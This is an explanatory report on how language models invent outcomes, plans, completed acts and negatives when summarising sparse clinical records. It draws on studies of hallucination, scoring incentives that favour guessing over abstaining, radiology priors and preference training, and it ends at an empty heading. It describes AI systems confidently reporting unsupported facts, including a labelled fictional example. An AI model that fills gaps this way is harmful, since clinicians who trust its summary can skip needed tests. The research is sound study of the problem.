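# How language models fill gaps when they summarise sparse clinical records

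## What a sparse record leaves out, and what counts as inventing it

Hospitals and clinics use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to summarise patients' records and draft consultation notes. The records often end without showing what happened to the patient, such as when there is a prescription but no later visit, or an abnormal test but no repeat. A model that summarises such a sparse record (one that lacks information a reader would expect) can state that the outcome is missing, leave it unmentioned, or write a plausible one of its own. Writing one is gap-filling, a type of the error researchers call hallucination, in which a model produces fluent text that its source does not support.

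A fictional record, written for illustration, shows how little it takes:

> Woman, 71. Started amiodarone. Palpitations eased within a week. TSH slightly raised. Recheck.

Amiodarone steadies an irregular heartbeat. It is also rich in iodine and can upset the thyroid gland, hence the test for TSH, thyroid-stimulating hormone, whose level tends to rise when the gland underperforms. After "recheck" the record ends. Now suppose that a model returns this summary:

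> A 71-year-old woman started amiodarone, and her palpitations eased within a week. The team monitored her thyroid function, which returned to normal. She tolerated treatment well, with no complications. The team arranged cardiology follow-up, and close monitoring remained important.

Only the first sentence comes from the record. The rest is gap-filling, which is sorted into five categories below. These categories are this report's own rather than a published taxonomy, but most have close parallels in real output.

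1. An invented event or outcome. "Returned to normal" is a test result with no test behind it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a draft clinical note. On one telephone call the clinician remarks that they would normally examine the patient at this point and cannot. The note that came back has a physical-examination section describing the rash.

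2. An invented plan. Nobody in the record mentions cardiology. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, print a sample note that proposes a gastroenterology referral if symptoms persist, although the doctor in the transcript never raises one. They would let that pass as standard care (though not a test or procedure that the transcript never mentions), and where reasonable inference ends is a live dispute.

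3. A plan reported as carried out. "Recheck" is an instruction, and "monitored" is a completed act. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the patient still has to arrange an ECG, a heart tracing, with reception; the note has it performed in clinic that day.

4. Silence turned into a negative. The record contains no complications, which is a different thing from containing the finding that there were none. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives the example of "leg ultrasound negative" in a summary whose source offers no support for it.

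5. A general remark that implies facts. "Close monitoring remained important" reads like harmless advice. But "remained" presupposes that monitoring had been going on. This is probably the hardest kind to catch, because it offers no date, drug or result to look up.

A single phrase can combine two of these. "Leg ultrasound negative" supplies both a scan and its result.

A faithful summary of the same record is shorter and duller:

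> A 71-year-old woman started amiodarone, and her palpitations eased within a week. Her TSH was slightly raised, and the clinician wrote "recheck". The record contains no repeat result, later visit or outcome.

The last sentence is a statement of absence, worded as a claim about the record. "Nobody repeated the test" would be a claim about the patient's care, and would again turn silence into a negative. Where a form has a field for the outcome, the equivalent is abstention, which means leaving the field unfilled because the information is not in the record.

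### Faithful to the record, true of the patient

A summary is faithful when its source, the text the model received, supports everything in it. Faithfulness does not depend on what actually happened to the patient.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted any span that the article did not support as hallucinated, but exempted paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the article. One model correctly placed a London mayoral election in 2016, but the year still counted as a hallucination because the article never gave it. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address.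 The answer is true of the real world but contradicts the source.

A statement in a summary is unsupported if the source neither states nor implies it, and a contradiction if it conflicts with the source. Researchers usually call the first an extrinsic hallucination and the second an intrinsic one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article that says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the article. If a summary adds news of Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that addition is unsupported, because the article neither confirms nor rules it out. In the amiodarone case, a summary that gave the first thyroid test as normal would contradict the record. "Returned to normal" is unsupported, because the record contains no later result that could confirm or contradict it.

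(Older papers need some care here. For Maynez and colleagues an intrinsic hallucination is one that misrepresents material from the source, whether or not it contradicts it. Turning "recheck" into "rechecked" would be intrinsic by their definition and extrinsic by the later one.)

Nobody can tell from the record whether the invented ending is false, which is a problem for definitions of hallucination based on falsehood. Liu and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unknown relative to a reference world, and call only the false ones hallucinations. In their worked example of summarisation, they stipulate that the source is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", so an event missing from the source did not happen. A sparse record is incomplete by definition, so "returned to normal" is unknown and, read literally, their definition does not count it as a hallucination.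 That seems the wrong result for a clinical summary, because the next doctor will read that the thyroid is fine, with no sign that this is unknown. The test of support avoids the problem because a statement can fail it without anyone knowing the truth.

Omission is the reverse error, in which the summary leaves out something the source contains. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) includes a hospital report that lists repeat liver tests among the outstanding tasks. Summaries from two older open models, Gemma 2 and LLaMA, left out the repeat tests. A third model, Qwen2.5, also left them out and gave the patient's age as 45, which the report does not contain. (Das and colleagues class such omissions as "faithfulness hallucinations", so their categories differ from the ones used here.) A summary can also omit and invent at the same time.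 The fluent amiodarone summary adds a normal result and drops the word "recheck", and without that word a reader has little reason to be suspicious.

The invented ending may well be true. Early rises in TSH on amiodarone tend to settle within a few months, according to a 2024 review, *Amiodarone Therapy*. Guðjónsson, Jóhannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Amiodarone induced thyroid dysfunction*, also describe a slight, temporary rise as expected in the first 60 to 90 days. But they followed 262 people in Iceland who began the drug in 2014, and found that new cases of an underactive thyroid were most frequent in the first year of treatment, at 9.8%. A woman whose TSH has just gone up could therefore have had either outcome, and the record doesn't show which. A summary that says her TSH "returned to normal" presents a common outcome as her own result.

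### Why silence is ambiguous

When a record stops at "recheck", there are at least three possible explanations: nobody repeated the test, somebody did but never wrote it down, or the result is in a document the model did not receive, such as a hospital letter or another clinic's notes.

People who study medical records run into the same ambiguity. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) video-recorded 49 visits to US Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes. Nine notes did not specify when the patient should return, and the researchers leave open whether a follow-up plan was ever made in some of those visits. Findings do often go unrecorded. In an earlier study they cite, actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians, whose notes left out 455 findings that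 belonged in them.

Information also gets lost between documents. A 2011 study, *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics*, found that clinicians made decisions without key information for 15% of 1,161 patients. A fifth of the affected patients were judged to be at risk of harm. Clinicians lacked one or more important pieces of information far more often than they lacked the whole record. The causes included hospital mergers and computer systems that do not connect.

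Coded records rarely show that a clinician looked for a disease and did not find it, so "no disease" and "never investigated" look the same. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (2021) calls this hidden missingness. The paper distinguishes a "strong no", based on good information, from a "weak no", based on little.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for answering "no" when the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question. The evidence must be complete for the scope it covers, and the question must fall wholly within that scope. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". If a chart lists every drug given during an admission and no antibiotics appear, a summary can say "no antibiotics during the admission", but it can't say whether any were given the week after. The question "Did she have complications on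 amiodarone?" covers her whole treatment, while the record covers roughly the first week, so if the record mentions no complications, the answer is "unknown".

Min and colleagues built pairs of questions with identical facts, changing only how much the evidence covered. Models from three families often answered "no" when the right answer was "unknown", especially when the text only implied that it was incomplete. Most clinical records are like this, with nothing to mark where their coverage stops being complete.

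People also mistake a missing record of a test for evidence that the test wasn't done. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice* (van der Meer, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses general-practice data on 1,306 patients starting long-term amiodarone. For 17.3% of them, the data contained no thyroid test in 18 months, although guidelines recommend one every six months. The results section describes these patients as having no "recorded" tests, but the conclusion describes them as having no tests "performed". The second claim is stronger, and a test recorded only in a hospital's system would make it false.

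### Documents with a slot for the ending

Hospitals write discharge summaries when patients leave, for the family doctor or whoever takes over their care. The summaries cover why the patient came in, what happened, and what remains to be done. The last part can be long. The report that Das and colleagues reproduce lists hepatitis tests, blood cultures and the final reading of an MRI scan as pending. A SOAP note covers a consultation under four headings: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (examination findings and test results), Assessment (the clinician's judgement) and Plan. AI scribes commonly draft notes in this format, and a clinician then signs them.

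These formats include headings for results and follow-up whether or not there is anything to record. A consultation may end without any mention of a next visit, but the note still has a follow-up heading, and it looks unfinished if that heading is left empty.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that could lead a model either to fill gaps or to leave them. Its SOAP template has a "Follow-up" entry for any plan to see the patient again. The model may also return "NOT MENTIONED", leave out a section with no information, or mark a problem's status as unknown. Yet the style rules in the same prompt tell the model always to document whether the patient has drug allergies. If nobody raised allergies in the consultation, neither answer has any support. When doctors checked the notes from this and other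 prompts against the transcripts, they found fabrications mainly in the plan section. This fits the idea that an entry to fill leads the model to invent content, but is far from proving it.

Templates may have a similar effect on people. The Veterans Affairs system that Weiner and colleagues studied lets clinicians insert stock text, including generic findings for a physical examination. Close to half of the notes referred to information that reviewers could not find in the transcript, and the researchers name templates as a likely contributor. (Some of it may have been real: a clinician can see a swollen ankle without remarking on it.)

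AI scribes can fill gaps with quite bizarre details. In one recording the patient's name is inaudible, and a scribe's note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure of some kind in about a third of notes. They describe the products as filling unknowns with invented specifics rather than flagging them. They did not count how often a product flagged an unknown, so their description covers only the errors they found and doesn't show how often products invent details.

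### How an invented outcome can do harm

"Recheck" means that a test is still due. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises clinicians to consider repeating thyroid tests every six weeks in patients on amiodarone whose results are borderline. For some raised TSH results in the first three months of treatment, it recommends observation and a repeat test three months later. A doctor who reads in the fluent summary that the thyroid has been checked and is normal has no obvious reason to order the test again. If the patient's TSH was still climbing, her thyroid may go on failing untreated. In the Icelandic cohort, every patient who developed overt hypothyroidism started thyroid replacement.

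An invented result could plausibly lead a clinician to skip a test, although this is an inference. The Australian figures suggest that monitoring of this drug is patchy even without false reassurance. The invented result can also spread to other documents. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review of diagnostic error, describes clinicians under time pressure copying old notes forward without rereading them. If "returned to normal" is copied into later letters, a reader will find several documents that appear to agree but all rely on a test that may never have been done.

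## Why models fill gaps: theory and experiments on training data

### The likely continuation

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is small when that probability was high and very large when it was close to zero.

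Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the training texts that open like the amiodarone record give a result for the repeat test, and the other 20% stop at "recheck". A model that gives a result a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50. A model that gives it 0.2 averages 1.33, and a model that always stops has an infinite penalty, because it gives zero probability to a continuation that does occur. Training therefore moves the model towards 0.8. When the model writes by sampling from its probabilities, it will supply a result about four times in five, whether or not this woman had a second blood test.

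The argument assumes that most clinical texts go on to report an outcome. This is plausible, since people tend to write cases up once they are over, but it is probably truer of discharge summaries than of a family doctor's running notes.

One might hope that good enough training text would cure the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that it would not: a well-calibrated pretrained model will make certain kinds of mistake even if everything it reads is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Take a pile of texts, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. Call a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Then:

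> error rate of the model's own writing ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives them.

The model gives any error that the classifier labels valid a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice the error's weight in the pile. It therefore writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear there. Valid texts that the classifier rejects have a model probability of at most 1/|E|. The model gives all texts at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does (to within δ). Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

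A model writes errors where it would be bad at telling valid texts from invalid ones. It can learn to recognise bad spelling because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result of one woman's repeat thyroid test also follows no pattern, and it isn't in the training text at all.

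Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not trained further. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, though it predicts text very badly. The models that hospitals use have all had further training, so something else must explain why they still hallucinate.

### Why guessing beats "not known"

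Kalai and colleagues point to the way developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is, because an abstention always scores 0 and at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

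Imagine a form with a field for the repeat TSH, and a model that puts a 70% probability on a normal result. Writing "normal" has an expected score of 0.7 and writing "not recorded" has an expected score of 0. Now take L points off for a wrong answer. The guess is then worth 0.7 − 0.3L, which is 0.4 if L is 1 and −0.2 if L is 3, so at the higher penalty the model does better to abstain. In general a guess with probability p of being right beats an abstention when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Somebody who wants guesses only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). (For a threshold of 75% the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2. Its own formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the version that *Nature* published in April 2026.)

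That later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence that the incentive is real. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. The paper also reports a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model generates two answers and abstains if it judges them inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have left it out.

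This shows that the usual scores favour guessing, but not that they cause it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing cause because it changes the reward during training. Models, particularly larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance when they received a moderate reward for "I don't know". The size of the reward directly controlled this trade-off.

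This argument is hard to carry over to summaries because all these scores reward true statements, while a faithful summary needs statements that the record supports. Suppose the record contains no repeat TSH result, but the model is 95% sure that the TSH returned to normal. Under a penalty of 9, which is meant to discourage guesses below 90% confidence, writing "normal" has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is still higher than the score for abstaining, even though the record doesn't support the statement. If a grader checked each sentence against the record instead, "no repeat result is recorded" would be correct and guessing would gain nothing.

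The incentive to guess therefore depends on what the grader compares the summary with. For years, the usual automatic scores compared it with a reference text written by a human. If the clinician who wrote the reference knew an outcome missing from the record, these scores reward guessing, because an invented outcome might match the reference and a statement that the outcome is not recorded cannot.

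### The slot under a heading

A heading makes a model more likely to state an outcome. Clinicians writing freely can leave out "Follow-up" when they have nothing to put under it, so in ordinary notes the heading mostly appears before a plan. A model trained on such notes learns that a plan follows the heading. A template, however, prints the heading in every note, including those where a clinician would have left it out. In the 80/20 illustration above, the probability of stopping was 0.2. After a printed heading, it may be close to zero.

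This is an inference from how next-word prediction works, and Kalai and colleagues do not discuss headings.

### What the theory predicts, and the rates it can't give

The theory predicts the direction of the error well. It implies that a model will fill a gap with the usual outcome, which for a slightly raised TSH early in amiodarone treatment is "returned to normal". It also implies that the model will write this fluently and without doubt, because the clinicians whose notes it imitates were reporting results they had seen.

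The inequality does not show how often this happens when there are only a few possible answers. The thyroid test, for example, might have three possible outcomes: normal, still raised, or an overtly failing gland. The valid responses are the true outcome and "not known", and the errors are the other two outcomes, so |V|/|E| is 2/2, or 1. Even if the classifier does no better than a coin toss, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1 − δ, which is zero or less, so it allows any error rate. For a birthday the same fraction is only 2/364, so the theorem can set a meaningful minimum error rate. It would also set some minimum for a precise invention, such as a TSH value to one decimal place with a date attached, but it is least informative about the vague and common outcomes that read best in a summary.

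Nor do the theorem's errors coincide with unsupported statements, since a lucky guess counts as valid. Rates have to come from counting.

### Radiologists and the scan the model never saw

Experiments on chest X-ray reports give the clearest causal evidence, though most date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. The models wrote reports from images rather than summaries from notes, but the gap arises in the same way. Radiologists usually have the patient's earlier scans and write comparisons, such as "the heart is unchanged" or "the fluid has increased". When researchers train a model on single scans paired with these reports, the model has no earlier scan in its input, so it can learn only that such reports often contain the word "unchanged".

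They contain it very often. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports, for 18 keywords that signal a comparison. They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. (That is somewhat too high, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "emphysematous change", which compare nothing.)

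Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model called RadTex on the same collection. When they ran it on new images, 43.0% of the reports it generated referred to an earlier examination that it had never received. After they deleted sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8%. CheXpert F1, a score for whether the report names the right abnormalities, also fell by 4.0%. This is some of the most direct evidence in the field that training text can cause a model to invent details.

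It is safest to read the 99.8% as a fall in certain words, though, because the same pattern-matching chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards. Quigley and colleagues list the strings "prior" and "compar" for deletion, but a report can make a comparison without using either. Their sample report from the final model includes "Mediastinal contours are stable in appearance", which makes a comparison when there is nothing to compare with. The fall in comparisons was probably smaller than 99.8%, and the original 43.0% was probably an undercount for the same reason.

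Deleting whole sentences also loses information. "Consolidation has worsened" compares two scans, but it also reports that the patient has consolidation now. Ramesh and colleagues had tried to keep that part by rewriting the reports. They edited 103 reports by hand, used them to train a small language model to label every word "keep" or "remove", and ran it over the whole collection. Then they retrained a report generator on the rewritten collection, and its scores against expert-edited reports rose slightly. This is weaker evidence about causes than the RadTex experiment, because their generator selects existing reports or sentences to match a new image. Once the comparisons were removed from the collection, it had few left to select.

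Some sentences cannot be repaired from the report alone. For example, "Heart size is stable" does not show whether the heart is large or normal. Ramesh and colleagues told their medical annotators to replace it with the heart's current state, but a program with only the report would have to make that state up. This would add invented details to data meant to discourage models from filling gaps.

### Training against the comparison

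*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct a finished model without changing its original training. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs, one preferred and one not. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the other, taking the model's starting probabilities as the baseline. The dispreferred outputs were 19,806 real reports likely to contain comparisons with prior exams, and the preferred outputs were versions that GPT-4 had edited to remove those comparisons.

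Before this training, the model wrote 1.34 lines per report that referred to an earlier scan. Afterwards it wrote 0.28 to 0.42, a 3.2- to 4.8-fold reduction, depending on how much weight the training gave to lines unrelated to comparisons.

Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the edited reports alone, without the pairs. This hardly helped, as the model still wrote 1.28 lines with a reference per report, and they conclude that better data alone is not enough. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the edited reports still contained many references. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of them. By the team's keyword count, 23,169 lines with a reference remained in the 19,806 edited reports, or 1.17 per report, so a model that learned to imitate those reports should write about that many. The experiment therefore can't show what clean data would have done, and it doesn't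 necessarily contradict the RadTex result.

The preference training also made reports less accurate in the setting that suppressed comparisons most strongly. A radiologist or radiology resident reviewed the reports for 33 of the studies without knowing which model had written each one. Before the training, 64% of the reports (21) had an error serious enough to affect the patient's care, compared with 85% (28) in the strongest setting. Chance may account for part of this increase, since the counts are small and the other two settings came out at 64% and 70%. But RadGraph-F1, an automatic measure of clinical accuracy, also fell in the strongest setting, from 0.20 to 0.17 over the full test set of 1,383 studies.

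More recent work addresses the mismatch by supplying the missing context during training. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model that takes both images and text. They trained the first on single images, and the second with the reason for the scan, the technique, additional views and, where they existed, earlier scans and their reports. When tested with none of this context, the first version used words implying a comparison in 22.9% of its findings sections, and the second in 10.7%. For the impression, the short conclusion of a report, the figures were 43.8% and 25.8%.

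What makes this interesting is that the second version still learned from reports with comparisons in them. In its training, however, a comparison often had an earlier scan to go with it, so the model could learn to write "unchanged" when there was something to compare and to hold back when there wasn't. It learned this only partly, since a quarter of its impressions still contained such words. (Some of those may be innocent. The list of 33 indicators includes "new" and "developing".)

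### Doctors who knew more than the notes

The same mismatch occurs in text. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used records from a Boston hospital. The source was the "brief hospital course", an account of the stay written for other clinicians. The reference text was the discharge instructions that a doctor had written for the patient in plain language. Two sixth-year medical students, both already working in hospital, checked 100 of the doctors' summaries and marked everything that was unsupported by the source, contradicted it, or was medically wrong.

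Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 such items, nearly three per summary, of which 271 were unsupported and 15 were contradictions. They argue that most of these should not count as doctors' mistakes, because a doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, that is recorded elsewhere, or that changed just before the patient went home. A model trained on the pairs has no access to that information. It is given thousands of examples in which the hospital course has no follow-up appointment but the reference text includes one.

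The same two annotators marked 114 items in 100 model-generated summaries. This count is not good evidence that the models were more faithful than the doctors in any useful sense, because the doctors were drawing on information outside the source, and the generated summaries came from five versions of the models working on just 20 hospital courses. The annotators also disagreed often. Only 59% of the items in the generated summaries were found independently by both annotators.

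To test the effect of the training data, Hegselmann and colleagues then removed or replaced the marked items in the 100 doctor-written summaries and fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model once on the originals and once on the cleaned set. The model trained on the originals produced 2.60 unsupported or wrong facts per summary, and the model trained on the cleaned set produced 1.55. The number of missing key facts stayed about the same (3.77 and 3.73), so the improvement did not come from leaving more out. For one fictional patient, the first model's summary included an instruction to raise her metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in the source. The second model's summary did not include this, but both summaries included an unsupported instruction to continue antibiotics at home.

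GPT-4 received only five example summaries in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Across 20 summaries, it produced 14 unsupported or wrong facts with the original examples (0.70 per summary) and 8 with the cleaned ones (0.40 per summary). Hegselmann and colleagues call this difference marginal.

Their study also shows that choosing a model by how closely its summaries match reference texts can favour the one that best reproduces the doctors' additions. LED, an older model trained on about 80,000 of the doctors' summaries, had the best ROUGE scores, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with its reference. GPT-4, given no examples, scored well below it. But when the two annotators rated the summaries, GPT-4 was clearly better, including on consistency with the source.

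### Fine-tuning made it worse, preference training better

The most recent experiment of this kind, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, uses the same hospital's discharge instructions and the same rules for marking errors. The rules allow general remarks such as "please take your medications as prescribed". They count "Dr. ___ will follow up with you" as an error if the source mentions no follow-up, and "your symptoms responded well" as an error if nothing in the source supports it.

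Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 errors from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it worked from a prompt alone, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on the clinicians' own reference texts. Fine-tuning raised the summaries' average rating for fluency from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, but lowered their rating for consistency with the source from 4.08 to 3.03.

The remedy creates training pairs without human labelling. The model writes a summary, an automatic detector flags content that seems to lack support, and the model revises the summary until no flags remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The first draft serves as the dispreferred output and the revision as the preferred one. Preference training on these pairs cut the count to 15. The flags seem to matter, because the count was 31 when the model revised its drafts without them, under an instruction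 not to invent diagnoses or procedures.

Splitting the errors by type, for this study and for the Llama 2 experiment, brings out a pattern that the totals hide.

| Study and model | Training | Unsupported | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Doctors' summaries as written | 49 | 3 |
| | Cleaned summaries | 27 | 4 |
| *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the released model | 21 | 8 |
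| | Clinicians' reference texts | 50 | 7 |
| | Preference pairs | 7 | 8 |

Nearly all of the change after training is in unsupported statements. Unsupported procedures, for example, rose from 2 with the prompted Llama 3.1 to 11 after fine-tuning. The number of contradictions stays about the same, whether training makes the model better or worse. This is what one would expect if the reference texts teach a model to add unsupported statements, since cleaning the texts would reduce those additions but would not stop a model from misreading a dose. The counts are small and come from one hospital, but the two studies agree despite using different models and annotators.

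### Models that nobody trained on such references

Fine-tuning a model on reference summaries that don't match their sources can clearly cause gap-filling. But it may not explain the gap-filling people see today, because they now often get summaries by prompting a general model without training it further.

Early evidence suggested that such models mostly did not have this problem. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4, given no examples, averaged 0.45 unsupported or wrong facts per summary, far fewer than the fine-tuned Llama 2. Eight of GPT-4's nine errors fell into the catch-all category of unsupported words or phrases, and the ninth was an unsupported condition. These figures suggested that gap-filling might come mainly from bad training pairs.

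The 2026 comparison makes that hard to believe. GPT-5, working from a prompt alone, produced 36 errors on the same benchmark where the prompted Llama 3.1 8B produced 29. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it had no special training on this hospital's discharge instructions. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, produced 15 from a prompt, although only one clinician checked its output and the comparison is loose. Mismatched references are therefore one sufficient cause, and some other cause must be at work in GPT-5. (The published breakdown by type covers only Llama 3.1, so it is unclear how many of the 36 were invented events or outcomes and how many were contradictions.)

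The obvious candidate explanation is the general account, in which models tend to produce the likely continuation and later training only partly corrects this because developers' tests reward answers. For prompted models, the evidence for this account comes mostly from question answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each began its reply, comparing the score of the most likely word to open an answer with that of the most likely word to open an abstention. Some of the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, or with a necessary document removed, which is close to the situation of a model summarising a sparse record.

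The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, so the models carried usable information about what was missing. Yet the difference still favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to parts of the network's earlier layers that push towards answering, and parts of its later layers that push towards abstaining, often too weakly to change the outcome. A small classifier using the activity of those parts chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the score difference did.

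This fits the idea that models guess despite signs that they should not. It is still some way from clinical summaries. A question forces a choice between answering and abstaining, whereas a summary can pass over the missing outcome in silence, and a model that does so has neither guessed nor abstained. The ten models are also small, and none of the benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues is a test of clinical summarisation. (Larger tests of abstention and experiments that delete facts from a source come closer to the question.)

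The prompt may also be part of the cause. In the 2026 comparison, it specified one paragraph with the key events and findings, beginning "You were admitted", and included no instruction about missing information. GPT-5's 36 errors therefore can't show whether it would have left the gaps open if told that it could.

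## Experiments that remove or plant information

To call a statement invented, a checker has to establish that the record doesn't support it. The medical students who checked the Boston discharge summaries had to search a whole hospital course for each statement, and they often disagreed. An experimenter who deletes a fact from the record avoids most of this work. For example, if the record says the amiodarone patient's repeat TSH came back normal, an experimenter can delete that line and ask a model to summarise the rest. If the summary reports a repeat test, the model didn't get it from the record. Comparing this summary with the same model's summary of the full record shows what the deletion changed.

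The test may not work if the remaining text still implies the deleted fact, for instance if a clinician writes in a later letter that the thyroid has settled. It also may not work if the task doesn't depend on the fact, because a model can then do the task correctly without detecting the gap.

A limited search found no study that deletes outcomes or follow-up from clinical records and then counts how many the model invents in its summaries. *DistillNote* (2025) comes closest, but only in its scoring guide, which penalises summaries of admission notes for making definite statements about outcomes without support from the note. The available experiments mostly remove information from questions, conversations and case descriptions. How much they show about summaries depends on what the model had to write.

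### Half a message

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of open-ended medical conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models from mid-2026 responded to the shortened conversations. An answer passed if it acknowledged that something was missing, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. It failed if it was confident and definite, as though the information were complete.

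Afrasyab also used 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models got 92% to 96% of the original questions right. In one altered version, Afrasyab removed the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct". In another, Afrasyab removed the description of the patient and added an option for not having enough information. The prompt included a warning that such an option might be correct, which makes this an easy test.

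The table gives the share of confident answers where the model should have held back.

| Model | Half a message, judged by GPT-5.5 | Half a message, judged by the other companies' models | Correct option removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 6% | 15% |

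Opus did best in conversation and Gemini did worst. On the multiple-choice questions, Opus did worst, and Gemini did best when the correct option was missing. The samples are small, but Opus still did clearly worse than Gemini on both multiple-choice versions when Afrasyab raised the number of questions to 300. So there is probably no general ability to hold back that one test could measure, and none of these rates is a good guess at how the same model would treat a sparse record.

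The deletions were crude. Afrasyab audited 33 of the cut messages and judged that 14 were still answerable. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, which don't call for clinical caution. In one conversation, a woman six weeks after giving birth asks for a three-month plan for mild depression and mentions that she has good support. GPT-5.5 wrote the plan and failed, although her message reads as complete. In a better example, the message stops at "I'd like", and Grok confidently interpreted the user's cholesterol results without receiving the question.

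Cuts that left the relevant information in place don't explain the failures. Of the 28 answers to clinical messages that had really lost relevant information, the judges marked an average of 21% as failures, compared with 24% of all 50 answers in that sample.

But a response can fail here without inventing any facts. The depression plan may attribute nothing to the woman that she didn't write herself, and its fault, if it has one, is that it gives advice too readily. A summary fails when it makes a statement about the patient that the record doesn't support. The cuts also gave the models a clue that sparse records don't, because 24 of the 33 audited messages broke off in the middle of a word, whereas a note that ends with "Recheck" can look complete.

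The multiple-choice version is closer to filling in a form, since the model has to commit to a specific answer. Here too, the deletion has to remove something the question needs. When Afrasyab repeated the test on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, removing the context raised the "failure" rate to 86–92%, but those questions are short, and a model can answer most of them without the part Afrasyab removed.

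### Who decides that an answer was too confident

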